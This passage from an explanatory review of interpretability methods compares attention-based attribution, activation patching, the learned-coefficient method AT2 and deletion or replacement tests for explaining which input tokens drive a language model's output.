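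These findings are compatible with the RIFT results. A score whose curve matches the average of 1,000 texts describes where influence usually comes from, but it can still be useless for explaining one answer, which requires knowing which token mattered in that prompt.

The causal mask also helps explain why rollout did well in the original singular-or-plural test. That model had no causal mask, so early tokens had no more routes to the answer than later ones. Abnar and Zuidema had expected a bias towards early tokens in causal models and suggested correcting for it. Jin and colleagues tested only uncorrected versions, so a corrected rollout might do better than the ones they tested.

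### A marker that takes in an option's name

In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) studied Laya, a model in which interventions do show a relay. Laya has no causal mask and chooses between options such as "billing" and "technical". Each option is a name and a description preceded by a marker token, and Laya computes the option's score from the marker's final hidden state.

The researchers moved each name to another option's description and tested whether the model followed the name or the description. On a sample of 320 questions, a fine-tuned version of the model chose the option with the right name but the wrong description 66.9% of the time. When they blocked the markers from attending to their own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28, this rate fell to 16.2%. With the names in their proper places, the same block barely changed accuracy (90.3% before, 90.0% after).

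Activation patching showed when the name's influence moves. It copied hidden states from a run with the proper names into a run with the swapped names. The table gives the share of the damage that patching repaired on the questions used to select components.

| States restored after layer | 12 | 15 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name tokens | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

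By layer 20, the marker holds almost all the information from the name that the decision depends on, and changing the name's own state makes little difference. Blocking attention between names and descriptions also has little effect, so the information doesn't reach the marker through the description.

Khan and colleagues then checked whether attention weights would have led them to the same conclusion. For each group of four neighbouring layers, they compared the attention from markers to names with the effect of blocking that connection in those layers, and found a rank correlation of 0.73. Across all 448 individual heads, the correlation between a head's attention to the name and the effect of ablating that head was 0.01.

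The first figure is less reliable than it looks because the 13 groups of layers overlap. The two figures also come from different interventions. For groups of layers, the researchers blocked one connection and left the rest of what the heads did unchanged. For single heads, they replaced the head's entire output at every position with an average. A head that mostly attends to names might also have another important function, or other heads might attend to the same names. The largest effect of any single head on the model's choices was 8.8 percentage points, so the computation does seem to be spread over many heads. Blocking the connection to the name in one head at a time would be a fairer test of how informative attention weights are.

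Still, these results are a reason not to choose a head by its attention map. One head in layer 16 gave 74.8% of its attention to the name, but that does not show that the head explains the decision.

### Learning which heads to trust

If attention is informative in some heads and not in others, a method could learn the difference. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, do this with a method called AT2, which gives each head one coefficient. The score of a source $s$, which can be a token or a whole sentence, is

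$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,\mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $\mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that the generated words give to the source in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the coefficient.

The coefficients come from ablations. For each of 2,000 training examples, the researchers made 32 versions in which each source had a 50% chance of being hidden from every head in every layer. They recorded how likely the model was to produce its original response in each version, and chose the coefficients whose summed scores best predicted that likelihood. Learning the coefficients takes about as much compute as running the model 64,000 times, but scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of one run.

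On summaries, question answering and the written reasoning of a DeepSeek model, AT2 did about as well as methods that run many new ablations for each response. It clearly beat gradients and a plain average over all heads. In one example, where a model had to find a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report, AT2 picked out words related to the answer, while the plain average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. The coefficients also worked on new kinds of tasks, so they probably reflect something stable about the heads.

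AT2's training target includes relayed information, because hiding a source from every position also blocks what would have reached the answer through a comma or another word. But AT2 predicts this target from direct attention only. If the generated words attend to the comma and not to "awful", no set of coefficients can capture the fact that this particular comma got its content from "awful". Scoring whole sentences should reduce the problem, because a word and the comma that relays its information are usually in the same sentence. It won't help when information moves further, such as to a label several lines later.

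Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention two other limits. The method adds up the effects of sources, so it can't represent interactions between them. Attention also reflects all the candidate outputs, including those the model doesn't generate. If "cat" and "dog" were both candidates, the model would attend to evidence for both, even though only one of them appears in the response.

### Deletion and replacement as ground truth

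Most of these comparisons judge attribution scores by the effect of deleting or replacing part of the input. One problem with this standard is redundancy. If a prompt states a fact twice, deleting either statement alone may change nothing, as with noising, so both get a score of zero.

Random deletions of the kind that AT2 uses help because they sometimes remove both statements. Suppose the model answers correctly whenever at least one statement is present. It is then always right when the first statement is present, and right half the time when the first is deleted, because the second is still there in half of those cases. Each statement therefore gets a score of 0.5. But each would also get 0.5 if the model needed both statements, because it would be right half the time with the first and never without it. An additive score can't distinguish two redundant statements from two essential ones.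 Deleting one statement at a time can, because each statement scores 0 if they are redundant and 1 if both are needed.

Redundancy among heads causes the same problem. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that knocking out all the heads that copy "Mary" into the answer reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. Anyone who judged an attribution method by this result would mark it down for crediting those heads.

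The results of an intervention also depend on the replacement value. The same researchers got noisy results when they set a head's output to zero, so they replaced it with an average instead. Every sentence in their main set repeated a name, and an average over that set would still have contained information about the repeat, so they averaged over sentences with three different names.

Unnatural inputs can also distort the comparison between methods. Ferrando and colleagues note earlier evidence that deletion tests favour methods that also alter the input, perhaps because both respond to the same unnatural text. Chen and colleagues found another distortion in their test, which sets input vectors to zero in order of importance and tracks the probability of the next word. In about two thirds of ordinary sentences, GPT-2 predicted only a line break or punctuation, and such predictions became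 more likely as the context degraded. They kept only sentences with a confident, meaningful prediction.

Even then, the deletion test missed an important difference between the methods. UNPACK scored 0.085 and Information Flow Routes 0.084, compared with about zero for a random ranking, but Information Flow Routes gives the same attribution scores whether the reader asks about "Mary" or "John". A method can do well on this kind of test by finding influential tokens, even if it doesn't show which answer they favour.

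Replacing a word with a similar one keeps the text more natural, but the result depends on the choice of word. In the RIFT tests, the effects of two random replacements for the same tokens correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71, so a single replacement gives a noisy label. The label also ignored whether a change helped or hurt the right answer. Two replacements can both show that a word matters while measuring different effects. In the repeated-name sentence, replacing the second "John" with "Tom" removes the repetition, while replacing it with "Mary" makes "John" the right answer.

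Deletion and replacement don't test the route information takes through the model, so a method could predict every replacement effect correctly and still describe the wrong route. In Laya, only the patched hidden states show that the marker has become the carrier by layer 20. To test the route, researchers would have to compare the method's scores with patching results at each position and layer, preferably in cases where the source and the carrier are known to be different tokens.
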